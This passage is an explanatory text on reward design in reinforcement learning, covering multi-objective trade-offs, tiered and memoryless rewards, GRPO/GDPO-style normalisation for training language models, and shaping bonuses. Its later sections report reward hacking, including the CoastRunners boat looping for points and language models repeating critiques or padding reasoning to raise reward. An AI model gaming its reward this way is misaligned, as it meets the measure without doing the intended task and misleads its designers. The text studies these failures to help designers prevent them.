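The goal is to minimise the average time while completing at least 88% of missions, so the averaging comes before the goals are combined. Three of the nine possible policies meet the threshold. Flying indirectly both ways completes every mission and takes 22 on average. Flying indirectly out and directly back completes 90% of missions and takes 19.9. Flying directly out and indirectly back also completes 90% but takes 14.5, so it is the best policy.

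No weighted sum would select this policy, because it lies in a concave part of the trade-off curve between success and time. Flying indirectly both ways on a third of missions, and teleporting out and returning indirectly on the rest, also gives 90% success, with a shorter average time of 13. At least one of the two policies in that mix therefore scores higher than this policy under any weights.

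Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates the return from each action in each state and picks the action with the best estimate. The multi-objective version keeps a separate estimate for each goal and applies the designer's rule to those estimates to pick an action. In Space Traders, it found the best policy in only 1 of 20 training runs. In 13 of the runs, it learned to take the indirect route out and the direct route back.

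The decision at planet B causes this. A ship that has arrived safely has a success score of 0 so far, whichever way it came. From B, teleporting succeeds 85% of the time, which is below the 88% threshold, and the direct route succeeds 90% of the time. The direct route is also faster than the indirect one, so the agent takes it. The only way to keep the whole mission above 88% is then to fly indirectly on the way out. To do better, the agent at B would have to take into account the ships that never reached B, but its estimates for B don't include them.

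Noise made the results worse, and in two of the 20 runs the agent ended with a policy that succeeds only 85% of the time. A threshold magnifies small errors, as an example adapted from Ding and colleagues shows. One action is worth (10, 5) and another (8.5, 6). An action's score is its second number, minus 100 if its first number is below 8.8. If an error of 0.5 raises the 8.5 to 9, the second action appears to score 6, against 5 for the first, but its true score is −94. With a weighted sum, an error that small could lower the agent's true score by only a similarly small amount.

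Ding and colleagues reduced the noise by shrinking the learning updates over time. With this change, the basic algorithm chose the wrong policy in all 20 runs. They then tried three remedies, and the table shows how many of 20 runs ended with the best policy for each.

| Method | Original task | With an extra stop on the direct route out | With time costs rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic algorithm | 0 | – | – |
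| Reward of −1 for any failure | 20 | 0 | – |
| Statistics on all missions | 20 | – | 0 |
| Commit to a whole policy at the start | 20 | 20 | 19 |

The new reward worked on the original task because the penalty for failures on the way out changed the running total at B. With an extra stop on the route, the failures happened later, so the total no longer reflected them. Committing to a whole policy works almost every time, but the agent has to try every possible policy. There are 9 in Space Traders and about 3.5 billion in a task with three actions and 20 states.

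These experiments cover one small task, one rule and one family of algorithms, but they show that a designer can write down exactly the right trade-off and still get the wrong behaviour. Correcting the reward by hand worked for one version of the task but failed on a closely related one.

### Tiers of good and bad states

In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Raman and colleagues avoid most of the trade-offs by asking the designer only to sort states into tiers, such as obstacles, ordinary states and goals. All the states in a tier get the same reward, and reaching a goal or an obstacle ends the task. The aim is only to avoid dominated policies. One policy dominates another if, by every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and at some point it is strictly better on at least one of the two.

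A reward function can rank states correctly and still lead to a bad policy. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random reward functions for a small textbook grid with lava and a goal. All of them gave lava the lowest reward and the goal the highest, yet 90.5% led to a dominated policy. One mistake is to set the reward for ordinary states too high, as with the courier that got more reward by waiting outside the right door than by delivering.

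The condition that rules this out is

r(obstacle) < r(ordinary) / (1 − γ) < r(goal).

The middle term is the return from wandering forever. Any reward function that satisfies the condition leads to a policy that no other policy dominates, and the designer doesn't need to know how likely the agent's actions are to succeed. The courier example satisfies the condition, since −50.1 < −10 < 9.9.

But the courier also accepts a collision on nearly one trip in three, so meeting the condition is a modest achievement. A reckless policy that delivers quickly and a careful one that delivers slowly can both be undominated, and the condition doesn't determine which is better. Tiers protect against pointless losses, but the designer still has to choose how to trade off goals against obstacles.

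With more than three tiers, each reward must be more than 1 / (1 − γ) times as negative as the one above it, and the top one can be at most 0. The agent then moves up the tiers as fast as it can and avoids falling back. On a grid where it had to collect four flags in order, it learned faster with these rewards than with a plain penalty of −1 per step. However, the penalties grow quickly with the number of tiers. At the courier's discount of 0.99, the rewards for six tiers could start at 0, −0.1, −10.1 and −1,010.1 and reach about −10 million. When Zhou and colleagues rescaled such rewards to the range from −1 to 0 for training neural networks, the rewards for the upper tiers became almost identical. In one of three test environments, using more than five tiers slowed learning.

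### Giving the agent the weights as an input

The designer may not know the right weights before training, or the weights may change. In Ding and colleagues' example, a traveller with a fixed budget needs one plan, but a traveller who hasn't decided how to balance cost against time needs several to choose from.

An agent can prepare for changes in the weights by taking them as an input, just as a multi-goal agent takes the destination. If it trains with many different weights, the user can change them later without retraining it. Vamplew and colleagues consider this a major advantage of keeping the rewards separate, because the agent can learn about every component, even those that currently have little weight, and adapt almost immediately when priorities shift. An agent that has only ever received the total can't do this, because it can't tell how much each component contributed.

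Using a label makes the learning problem harder, and the agent has to be able to see the label. A label also doesn't extend what a weighted sum can express. A courier trained on every pair of weights for the two wings would still never choose (4, 4).

### What no memoryless reward can express

The difficulties so far come from trading one goal against another, but a single simple instruction can also be difficult. Abel and colleagues describe an environment with two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2. The task is to take each action in exactly one state. The two acceptable policies are action 1 on the left with action 2 on the right, and the reverse.

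No memoryless reward (also called a Markov reward) makes these two policies better than all the others. If both are optimal, then both actions must be optimal in the left state, because one policy uses action 1 there and the other uses action 2. The same is true in the right state. An agent that takes action 1 in both states therefore always chooses an optimal action, so it does as well as the two acceptable policies, although it fails the task. The proof in Abel and colleagues' appendix uses the fact that whether an action is optimal in one state can't depend on which optimal action the agent picks in the other. Changing the discount or the way the states connect doesn't help. A more natural task with the same problem is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the agent's position.

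Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth axiom. Under this axiom, putting the same first step before two possible futures may shrink the difference between them but can't reverse which one is preferred. In the two-state task, the better action on the right depends entirely on what the agent did on the left. An ordinary reward works once that earlier action is added to the state.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that takes an environment and a list of acceptable policies, and either returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. It compares each acceptable policy with the unacceptable ones that differ from it in a single state, then solves the resulting inequalities. If no suitable reward function exists, one possible reason is that the state leaves out something the task needs.

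Abel and colleagues found such tasks in nearly every setting they tested. They sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. The share of sets with no reward function grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a reward function in each of two environments without having one that works in both, so a designer may be unable to write a single function for every building.

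### Alternatives to a memoryless reward

If a memoryless reward can't express the task, the designer can specify it another way. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. One is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The paper determines whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

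The result is only a partial order. Five of the methods each allow some ranking that none of the other four can produce:

| Method | What the designer specifies | A strength or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Rewards that depend on a small memory of past events | Can't make a policy's value jump after a tiny change in the policy |
| Linear temporal logic | A formula that is true or false of each run, such as "always avoid the lobby" | Can't strictly rank three fixed policies in a world without chance |
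| Limit average reward | The average reward per step over an endless run | Ignores anything that happens only at the beginning |
| Outer non-linear reward | A function of the expected return | Can ask for an outcome with at least 50% probability and nothing more |
| Regularised reward | The usual rewards plus a term for how the agent spreads its choices over actions | Can score the policy's randomness directly |

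A reward machine would handle the two-state task, because it can remember which action the agent took on the left.

Some methods that look different are equally expressive. When each run is scored before averaging, a single reward with an arbitrary function applied to the return can produce the same rankings as several rewards with a function that combines them. The proof works by choosing rewards that give every possible run a different return, so the function can identify the run from its return and look up its score. This is impractical for training a robot, and Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results depend on such unrestricted functions.

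The most expressive methods, such as listing the ranking of all policies outright, can express any objective, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise them in general. They found no method that is both this expressive and easy to train with. Their comparison covers only policies that ignore the past and discounts that stay constant. It also largely leaves aside how hard training is, which often decides the choice of method in practice.

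### Is one number enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) give the best-known defence of a single number in *Reward is enough*. They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 before the end. It learned to balance influence against territory and attack against defence, though none of these was part of its reward. They also write that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk.

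Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted combinations miss policies in the concave parts of the Pareto front, and that no single number can represent a strict priority of one goal over another. They also use the argument from generality against single rewards. A single reward is a list with one entry, so methods for lists also handle single rewards, but not vice versa. They give the example of evolution, which selects only for reproduction but produced animals with separate drives for hunger, thirst and pain that matter at different times and on different timescales. They concede that an agent with one reward might develop something similar internally, but they think building in separate goals is more practical.

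The two papers partly address different claims. Silver and colleagues explicitly separate their hypothesis, about the abilities an agent acquires while pursuing a reward, from the older reward hypothesis, about whether rewards can express every goal. An agent could become extremely capable by maximising a reward that misrepresents the designer's trade-offs. The missed policies and the impossibility of strict priority therefore count against the reward hypothesis much more than against Silver and colleagues' hypothesis.

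For the reward hypothesis itself, the answer depends on whether the designer's preferences obey the five axioms of Bowling and colleagues:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The designer can compare any two options, or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | Preferences don't go round in circles |
| Independence | Mixing two options equally with a third doesn't change their order |
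| Continuity | Between a better and a worse option there is always a break-even mixture |
| Temporal indifference | The same first step scales the difference between two futures by a fixed factor, from 0 to 1 |

The first four axioms are the classic conditions of expected utility theory, and they guarantee a number for every possible history. The reward for each step can then be the change in that number, but the agent or its designer might have to remember the whole history to compute it. The fifth axiom removes the need for memory. Its factor acts as the discount and may differ from step to step, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a reward function that works with a constant discount such as 0.99.

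Silver and colleagues say a reward can represent attitudes to risk, but this depends on the fifth axiom. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. If the designer penalises variation in the total heavily enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first number, so that the total is always 1. An agent that has forgotten the first number can't do this, but it can if the state includes that number.

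Defenders of the single number can argue that every counterexample breaks an axiom, and that the axioms describe what it means to have coherent goals. Critics can reply that "at most one collision in 10,000 trips" is a sensible instruction, so an axiom that forbids it is too strict. Subramani and colleagues raise this question without settling it, and mathematics alone can't settle it. The courier's designer can at least find out which view they hold by asking whether a collision rate just inside the limit is really much better than one just outside it. If the limit was only a convenient way of saying that collisions are very bad, a large penalty would be a better way to express that.

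Vamplew and colleagues give a practical argument, independent of the axioms, that people should be able to review and adjust an agent's trade-offs after deployment. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system that tracks its goals separately can detect that the right trade-off is unknown, and hand the decision to a person or shut down safely. Afterwards it can report what it gave up and for what. A designer who trains the courier on a single sum can still get part of this benefit by recording deliveries, collisions and energy use separately.

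## Keeping the intended weights when language models are trained on several rewards

The weights in a reward function affect an agent only through the training algorithm, which can change them. Engineers now often train one language model on several rewards, such as one for a correct answer, one for the required format and one for staying under a length limit. The usual algorithms rescale rewards before the model learns from them. After rescaling, meeting two goals may count no more than meeting one, and a goal the designer ranked second may dominate.

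### How GRPO scores an answer

During training, the model writes an answer to a prompt, and a fixed rule or another model scores it. The algorithm then works out the answer's advantage, which is how much better it scored than the model's typical answer to that prompt. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. An older algorithm, PPO, estimates the typical score with a second neural network, called a critic. GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, saves memory by doing without the critic, as Shen, Luo and colleagues explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). It samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

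A_j = (r_j − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here r_j is the reward for answer j, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. When there are several rewards, engineers usually add them up first, so r_j is their total.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that normalizing total rewards within a group can hide how many goals an answer meets. In its example, a group has two answers, and each of two goals is worth 1 point. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71. An answer that meets both goals therefore gets the same advantage as an answer that meets only one.

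Normalizing returns within each group would distort the courier's reward weights in the same way. In a group of two runs, the three-step delivery (a return of 9.50) gets an advantage of +0.71 whether the other run is the slow delivery (6.44) or a collision (−49.30). Larger groups preserve the relative sizes of the differences between returns within a group, but a group with a collision still has no more influence overall than a group where one trip was a little slow.

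### Normalising each reward first

Liu and colleagues' alternative, GDPO, changes the order of the calculation:

1. Within each group, it normalises each reward separately, using GRPO's formula.
2. It multiplies each result by the designer's weight and adds them up.
3. It normalises these sums over the whole batch (all the answers used for one update), so that extra rewards don't inflate them.

When the other answer meets neither goal, an answer that meets both now gets 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 before the third step, and an answer that meets only one gets 0.71. Some distinctions are still lost. For example, if one answer meets only the first goal and the other only the second, the two normalised rewards cancel under equal weights and both answers get 0, as in GRPO.

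Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on small open models. In the tool-calling task, the model chose a software function and filled in its inputs, with one reward for correctness and one for format. In the maths task, the rewards were for a correct answer and for using at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments).

| Model and measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tool-calling accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
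| Qwen2.5 1.5B, correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, tool-calling accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME answers over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

GDPO did better on every line, although both methods reduced the 7B model's accuracy on AIME. On a coding task with three rewards, programs from the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its answers exceeded the length limit less often.

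A simpler fix is to keep GRPO but stop dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages in the two-answer example then become ±0.5 and ±1. But when Liu and colleagues tried this on tool calling with the 1.5B model, the model never learned to structure its answers correctly (0% had the right format).

GDPO also discards the relative sizes of the rewards, which the designer may have wanted to keep. Dividing a reward by its own standard deviation cancels any constant factor, so rewards of 10 for a delivery and −50 for a collision would have the same effect as 1 and −1. To make a collision count five times as much, the designer has to put the 5 into the weights that GDPO applies in its second step. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that even then GDPO in effect divides each weight by that reward's standard deviation on each prompt,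 so a reward that varies only slightly on some prompt gets a large weight there. GRPO doesn't have this problem, because it adds the rewards before it divides.

### When lowering a weight does nothing

In the maths task, the models learned to write short answers well before they got better at the problems, and accuracy dropped in the meantime. Liu and colleagues tried to address this with the 7B model by lowering the weight on length while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME answers by less than 1.5 percentage points under either method. That share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

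Changing the reward itself worked better. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only when the answer was also correct, so short wrong answers no longer earned anything. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the level before training, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The effect of the weights also became more predictable, as each reduction in the length weight led to more long answers.

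### Rewards that seldom vary

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, offer a partial explanation for why goals progress so unevenly. A reward teaches the model nothing about a prompt if every answer in the group gets the same score. If an answer earns a pass-or-fail reward with probability p, the chance that a group of G independent answers contains both passes and failures is

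1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

If each answer earns a reward with probability p, a group of four answers is mixed (some earn the reward and others don't) 87.5% of the time when p is 0.5, but only about 3.9% of the time when p is 0.99. GDPO gives every mixed group the same total of squared advantages, G − 1, where G is the number of answers in the group. Over a batch, a reward with p = 0.5 therefore provides about 22 times as much signal as one with p = 0.99, even if the designer gave them equal weights.

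Their method, DARA, measures the share of mixed groups for each reward in every batch. It then multiplies the reward's advantages by

√(largest share / this reward's share),

up to a cap, which was 5 in the maths experiments. The square root is there because the signal is measured in squares. In the example, the rarer reward's advantages grow by a factor of about 4.7. A symmetric version applies the factor to all advantages. An asymmetric version applies it only to positive ones, so that a correct answer that runs too long doesn't get a much larger penalty.

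DARA mainly makes learning faster. In tool calling, the 1.5B model's format reward reached 0.8 after 14 or 15 steps with DARA, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO. In maths, the 7B model kept 99% of its training answers within the length limit after 50 steps with the symmetric version of DARA, 56 with the asymmetric version and 142 with GDPO. The symmetric version was less accurate, averaging 56.0% over five maths tests at step 50, against 57.5% for GDPO and 58.3% for the asymmetric version. A fixed weight of 5 on length also made answers shorter but reduced accuracy more than DARA did, so adjusting the weight during training seems to help.

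The same experiments weaken the case for GDPO. At step 50, GRPO was more accurate than GDPO on all three maths models, by 0.8 to 1.4 points, although more of its answers exceeded the limit.

### Goals the model has already mastered

A reward can be uniform within groups because nearly every answer fails or because nearly every answer passes. DARA raises the reward's weight in both cases. Two other methods lower it when nearly every answer passes, on the grounds that little is left to learn.

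Saturation-aware weighting, from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, starts from GDPO and multiplies each weight by

(1 − s)^γ,

where s is how far the reward's batch average has risen from its minimum (0) to its maximum (1), and γ sets the strength of the effect. (This γ is unrelated to the discount.) Take a format reward at s = 0.95 and a correctness reward at s = 0.4, with equal weights and γ = 0.75. The factors are about 0.11 and 0.68, so correctness now has more than six times the weight of format.

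This can make training discourage an answer it would otherwise encourage. Suppose an answer is well formatted but wrong, and before the correction its format advantage is twice its correctness disadvantage. Wang and colleagues derive the value of γ at which the total advantage changes sign, which here is ln 2 / ln(0.6 / 0.05), or about 0.28. Above that value, training makes the answer less likely.

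With small Qwen2.5 models, the method beat GDPO on accuracy in 12 of 15 maths comparisons, but it went over the length limit more often in 10 of them. Each setting had only one training run. A more careful comparison used two or three runs per method on a 7B DeepSeek model, and it included stage-aware weighting (SAW), the second of the two methods:

| Method | Average accuracy on four maths tests | Average length in tokens |
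|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| Stage-aware | 47.4% | 855 |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

Most of the gain over GDPO came with longer answers, a trade-off the method is meant to make. The comparison with stage-aware weighting is more informative because the answers were equally long.

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) weights each reward by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, to limit the effect of noise. In one of its examples, the reward for a nearly mastered goal varies by only 0.05 between answers, but GDPO turns those differences into normalised scores of 1.41. That is close to the 1.73 for a real difference on the other goal, and enough to reverse the order of two answers. This mostly affects graded scores, because a pass-or-fail reward can't vary by 0.05.

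On tool calling, stage-aware weighting raised GDPO's accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% with a 1.5B model and from 35.6% to 36.6% with a 3B model. The weighting added less than 3% to the time per step, while a method that compares the rewards' gradients added 159% or more. He and colleagues tested the weighting with only two rewards. The coefficient also depends on where a scale starts, so adding a positive constant to every score raises the mean and lowers the weight even though the answers haven't changed.

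The choice between DARA and the other two methods depends on how much a goal's last few failures matter. If 99% of answers are short enough, most designers would rather have the model work on correctness. But if a courier avoids collisions on 99% of its trips, saturation-aware weighting with γ = 0.75 would also cut the weight on collisions to about 3% of its original value. A designer who accepts only one collision in 10,000 trips would still need the collision rate to fall by a factor of 100.

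### Rewards that count the same thing twice

Giving the length reward only for correct answers also makes the two rewards rise and fall together. Olaleye and colleagues study how such correlations affect the weights. They split the normalised rewards into uncorrelated parts, each as close as possible to one of the original rewards. Adding the normalised rewards with weights w gives these parts weights of Σ^(1/2)w, where Σ is the correlation matrix of the rewards. With weights of 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the effective weights are about 1.12 and 0.89, so the first goal counts 1.25 times as much as the second instead of twice as much, as the designer intended.

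This is a distortion only if the designer meant the weights to apply to the separate parts. A designer who only wants the largest weighted total of the raw rewards has no reason to correct for correlation.

Olaleye and colleagues' method, WAS-PO, multiplies the normalised rewards by Σ^(−1/2) before adding them, which restores the chosen weights on the uncorrelated parts. The correction can overshoot. With two rewards weighted a and b, where a is larger, the weight on the second reward itself becomes negative once the correlation exceeds

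2ab / (a² + b²).

For weights of 1 and 0.5 the limit is 0.8. Above it, the algorithm trains the model to do worse on the second goal.

That happened in a test on school maths problems, with weights of 1 for a correct answer and 0.3 for presenting it in the required form. The correlation early in training was about 0.98, above the limit of 0.55. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. The model had learned to give correct answers in the wrong form, and the grader still marked them correct.

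The tool-calling results, all from a 1.5B model, were mixed:

| Number of rewards | Training reward, GDPO | Training reward, WAS-PO | Accuracy on new prompts, GDPO | Accuracy on new prompts, WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| 3 | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 1.257 | 1.306 | about 0.516 | about 0.486 |

With two rewards, WAS-PO did worse than GDPO in all seven runs. With three or four, it earned more reward than GDPO in every run, but its accuracy on new prompts was no better with three and worse with four. WAS-PO also normalises over the batch instead of within groups, and a small control experiment weakly suggests that this caused the shortfall with two rewards. Olaleye and colleagues don't recommend their own method for improving accuracy on new prompts. Their more useful advice is to merge rewards that measure nearly the same thing, which would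 also prevent a courier from being penalised once for a collision and again for the repair bill.

### Multiplying instead of adding

All of these methods add the rewards in the end, so a high score on one goal can make up for a low score on another. The geometric mean makes that harder. It multiplies N scores together and takes the Nth root:

R = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_N)^(1/N)

Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a higher ordinary average than three scores of 0.6 (0.63 versus 0.6), but a lower geometric mean (0.43 versus 0.6).

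Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *C-MORAL*, used it to train language models that modify drug molecules. The model has to improve some properties, such as toxicity, without worsening those that are already good enough. Before this training, a 7B Mistral model succeeded on 33.7% of molecules. GRPO with an ordinary average lowered the success rate to 24.2%, and the geometric mean raised it to 39.7%. Converting each property to a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 at the target, brought it to 48.9%.

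The normalised scores in GDPO can be negative, which rules out a geometric mean, so Gao and colleagues used a formula that stays close to the lowest score. Success rose from 9.5% with plain adding to 37.3% with this formula, and to 47.0% when the formula used the converted scores. No run added the converted scores, so mismatched scales may partly explain why adding did poorly.

Multiplying rewards works better with graded scores than with pass-or-fail ones. A failed goal scores 0, which makes the product 0, so if every answer in a group fails at least one goal, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

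ByteDance's *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which arranges the products and videos shown to shoppers, uses both approaches. It merges several predicted outcomes into one reward with a geometric-mean method, normalises that reward separately from a second one for business preferences, then combines the two rewards. Sales per user rose by 2.63% in a live test, but the test compared the whole system with its predecessor, so it can't show how much the reward contributed.

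### What to log for each reward

A single curve for the total reward would hide nearly all of these problems. A designer can record the following for each reward at little cost:

| Quantity | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Average raw score, as a share of the maximum | A goal that is mastered, stuck or getting worse |
| Share of groups in which the scores differ | How often the reward teaches the model anything |
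| Standard deviation within groups | Small fluctuations that normalisation will magnify |
| Correlation with every other reward | Double-counting |
| Weight after all corrections, with its sign | A minor goal that dominates, or one that training is reversing |
| Worst cases, such as the longest answer | Failures that the average hides |
| Score on new prompts | Gains that exist only in training |

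Average scores can stay high for a long time while some answers get worse. In Liu and colleagues' maths runs with a 1.5B model, GRPO's average length score stayed almost perfect throughout, but the longest answers in each batch began to grow sharply after about 400 steps.

A negative weight is worth investigating, but it doesn't always lead to a collapse. In Olaleye and colleagues' runs with three and four rewards, the typical correlations also implied negative weights, and no goal collapsed. The reversed length reward could vary only between 0.61 and about 0.76 among answers that earned it, so the model had little to gain by lowering it. In the maths test, by contrast, the model could give up the format reward completely without losing any accuracy. When a weight is negative, the designer therefore needs to track that reward's raw score and step in if it keeps falling.

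## How bonuses and penalties change the task

Every term in the courier's reward function so far measures something its designer cares about. Many reward functions also contain shaping terms, such as a bonus for each step towards the destination. The designer doesn't want these steps for their own sake, but the bonuses count towards the return like any other reward. The policy with the highest return may therefore collect bonuses and never deliver a parcel.

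Designers take this risk because success is rare at first. An untrained robot moves more or less at random. If it picks one of four directions at each step and the door is 20 steps away, its chance of getting every step right is about one in a trillion. Roundabout routes improve the odds, but many end in a collision or miss the deadline. Until its first delivery, the robot receives only rewards of −0.1 and −50.1, which can teach it to avoid collisions but can't show it where the door is.

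Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, describe the same difficulty for teams of agents, whose success depends on a long sequence of each other's actions. They add that most shaping in practice consists of bonuses for particular events, which aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

### Looping

Suppose the courier's designer adds +1 for each step that brings the robot closer to the door, and charges nothing for steps away from it. Driving straight to a door 20 steps away earns 0.9 per step after energy, plus 10 for the delivery:

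0.9 × (1 − 0.99²⁰) / 0.01 + 10 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 16.4 + 8.3 = 24.7.

The robot could instead shuttle between two cells forever, one step closer and one step back. It then gets the bonus on every second step and pays for energy on every step:

1 / (1 − 0.99²) − 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 50.3 − 10 = 40.3.

The best policy combines the two by driving 19 steps towards the door and then shuttling just outside it, for a return of about 48.5. During the first 19 steps, the training appears to have worked.

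A smaller bonus can avoid the problem. Delivering earns more than shuttling if the bonus is below about 0.4 per step, but this limit drops to about 0.22 when the discount factor is 0.999. Only a bonus below 0.2, the energy penalty for one step forward and one step back, is safe at any discount factor.

In the best-known real case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal, as described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. According to a passage quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It headed towards the goal for about half of each lap, so it earned a reward on every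 lap.

Klassen reduces the problem to a short chain of states without discounting. The agent receives −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so repeating them enough times gives more than the reward for reaching the goal, however large that reward is.

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the loop came from the game's own scoring, which gives points for hitting targets along the course and doesn't directly reward progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on that score. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing its laps to reach them just after they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more than human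 players on average. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. This could equally be called a badly chosen outcome, because the researchers had taken the score as a fair measure of racing and hadn't added the targets as a hint.

Language models can exploit repeated rewards too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that writes critiques and earns reward when they resemble human ones. The researchers first measured resemblance by recall, the share of the human points that the model covered, and the model learned to write far too many critiques. They then switched to a score that also includes precision, but late in a long training run, the model began repeating identical critiques. Its reward for the critiques rose while its reward for the final result fell. To fix this, the researchers told the grader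 to check for repeated arguments first.

A bonus can also reward an event that doesn't contribute to the goal. In Overcooked, a cooking game used to study cooperation, the built-in shaping gives 3 points for putting an ingredient in a pot and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. Urgun and Gungor point out that cooking can start before the recipe is complete, and that the 5 points don't depend on whether the soup matches an order. A cook can therefore earn 8 points from a one-onion soup that earns nothing when delivered.

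*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces several well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses and penalties that are not potential-based, meaning they don't come from changes in a score assigned to each state.

### Loitering

A bonus for a good position can be as harmful as one for movement. Suppose the designer wants to keep the courier away from walls and doorways, and gives it a reward of 0.3 for each step in the middle of the corridor. Subtracting the energy penalty leaves 0.2 per step. A courier that stops in the middle of the corridor forever has a return of 0.2 / 0.01 = 20. A courier one step from the door gets only about 10 for finishing, and a 20-step trip down the middle of the corridor has a return of only 11.9.

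A time limit changes the behaviour but doesn't fix it. If every episode ends after 100 steps and a delivery on the last step still counts as on time, waiting all 100 steps without delivering is worth 12.7. Waiting and then delivering on the last step is worth 16.4, so the robot learns to delay every delivery until then.

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, made a language model's reward depend on the length of its reasoning. With a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer, the reasoning of two models had kept growing until it ran past the 16,000-token limit, and accuracy had fallen. The new reward was higher for correct answers with shorter reasoning. It also penalized wrong answers less if the reasoning was longer, to encourage the model to think longer about questions it was likely to get wrong.

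This stabilised training and improved test results. But with enough training, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself, because repetition reduces the penalty for a wrong answer as much as thinking does. The model also tried fewer alternative approaches, which Yeo and colleagues estimated by counting the word "alternatively". Penalising repeated phrases shortened the reasoning and improved test results. The incentive to repeat was strongest when accuracy was low, so a weaker model needed a stronger repetition penalty.

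*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that models exploited rewards meant to encourage longer answers. The researchers designed a separate bonus for reasoning actions and capped the number of actions that could earn it.

### What a recurring payment is worth

Looping and loitering both come from a payment that the agent can collect again and again. Let V be the value of receiving r on every step forever. After the first payment the agent faces the same future, one step later, so

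V = r + γV, which gives V = r / (1 − γ).

If the agent receives a reward r only on every k-th step, starting now, the total discounted value is r / (1 − γᵏ). The shuttling robot gets its bonus every second step, so k = 2.

This value has to be compared with the reward for the step that ends the episode. The delivery step gives 9.9 after energy, so staying put is better whenever its net reward per step is above 9.9 × 0.01 = 0.099. A bonus of 0.2 per step is already slightly too much, because it leaves 0.1 after energy. Comparing the numbers in a reward table row by row can be misleading, since 0.2 looks tiny beside the 10 for a delivery.

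Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the robot give more weight to distant rewards, but it also multiplies the value of every recurring reward by ten and lowers the break-even recurring reward to about 0.0099. A designer who raises the discount factor to help with long trips may therefore cause loitering without changing the reward function.

Without discounting, the sum of repeated bonuses has no upper limit unless the episode must end. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, note that engineers commonly train language models without discounting (a discount factor of 1). Only the length limit then caps the total. For example, a bonus of 0.001 per token adds up to 16 over 16,000 tokens, while a correct answer might be worth 1.

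Paying a bonus only once per episode stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly. The CoastRunners boat could loop for points only because the targets reappeared. With one-time bonuses, the state has to record which ones the agent has already received, or the reward will depend on something the agent can't see.

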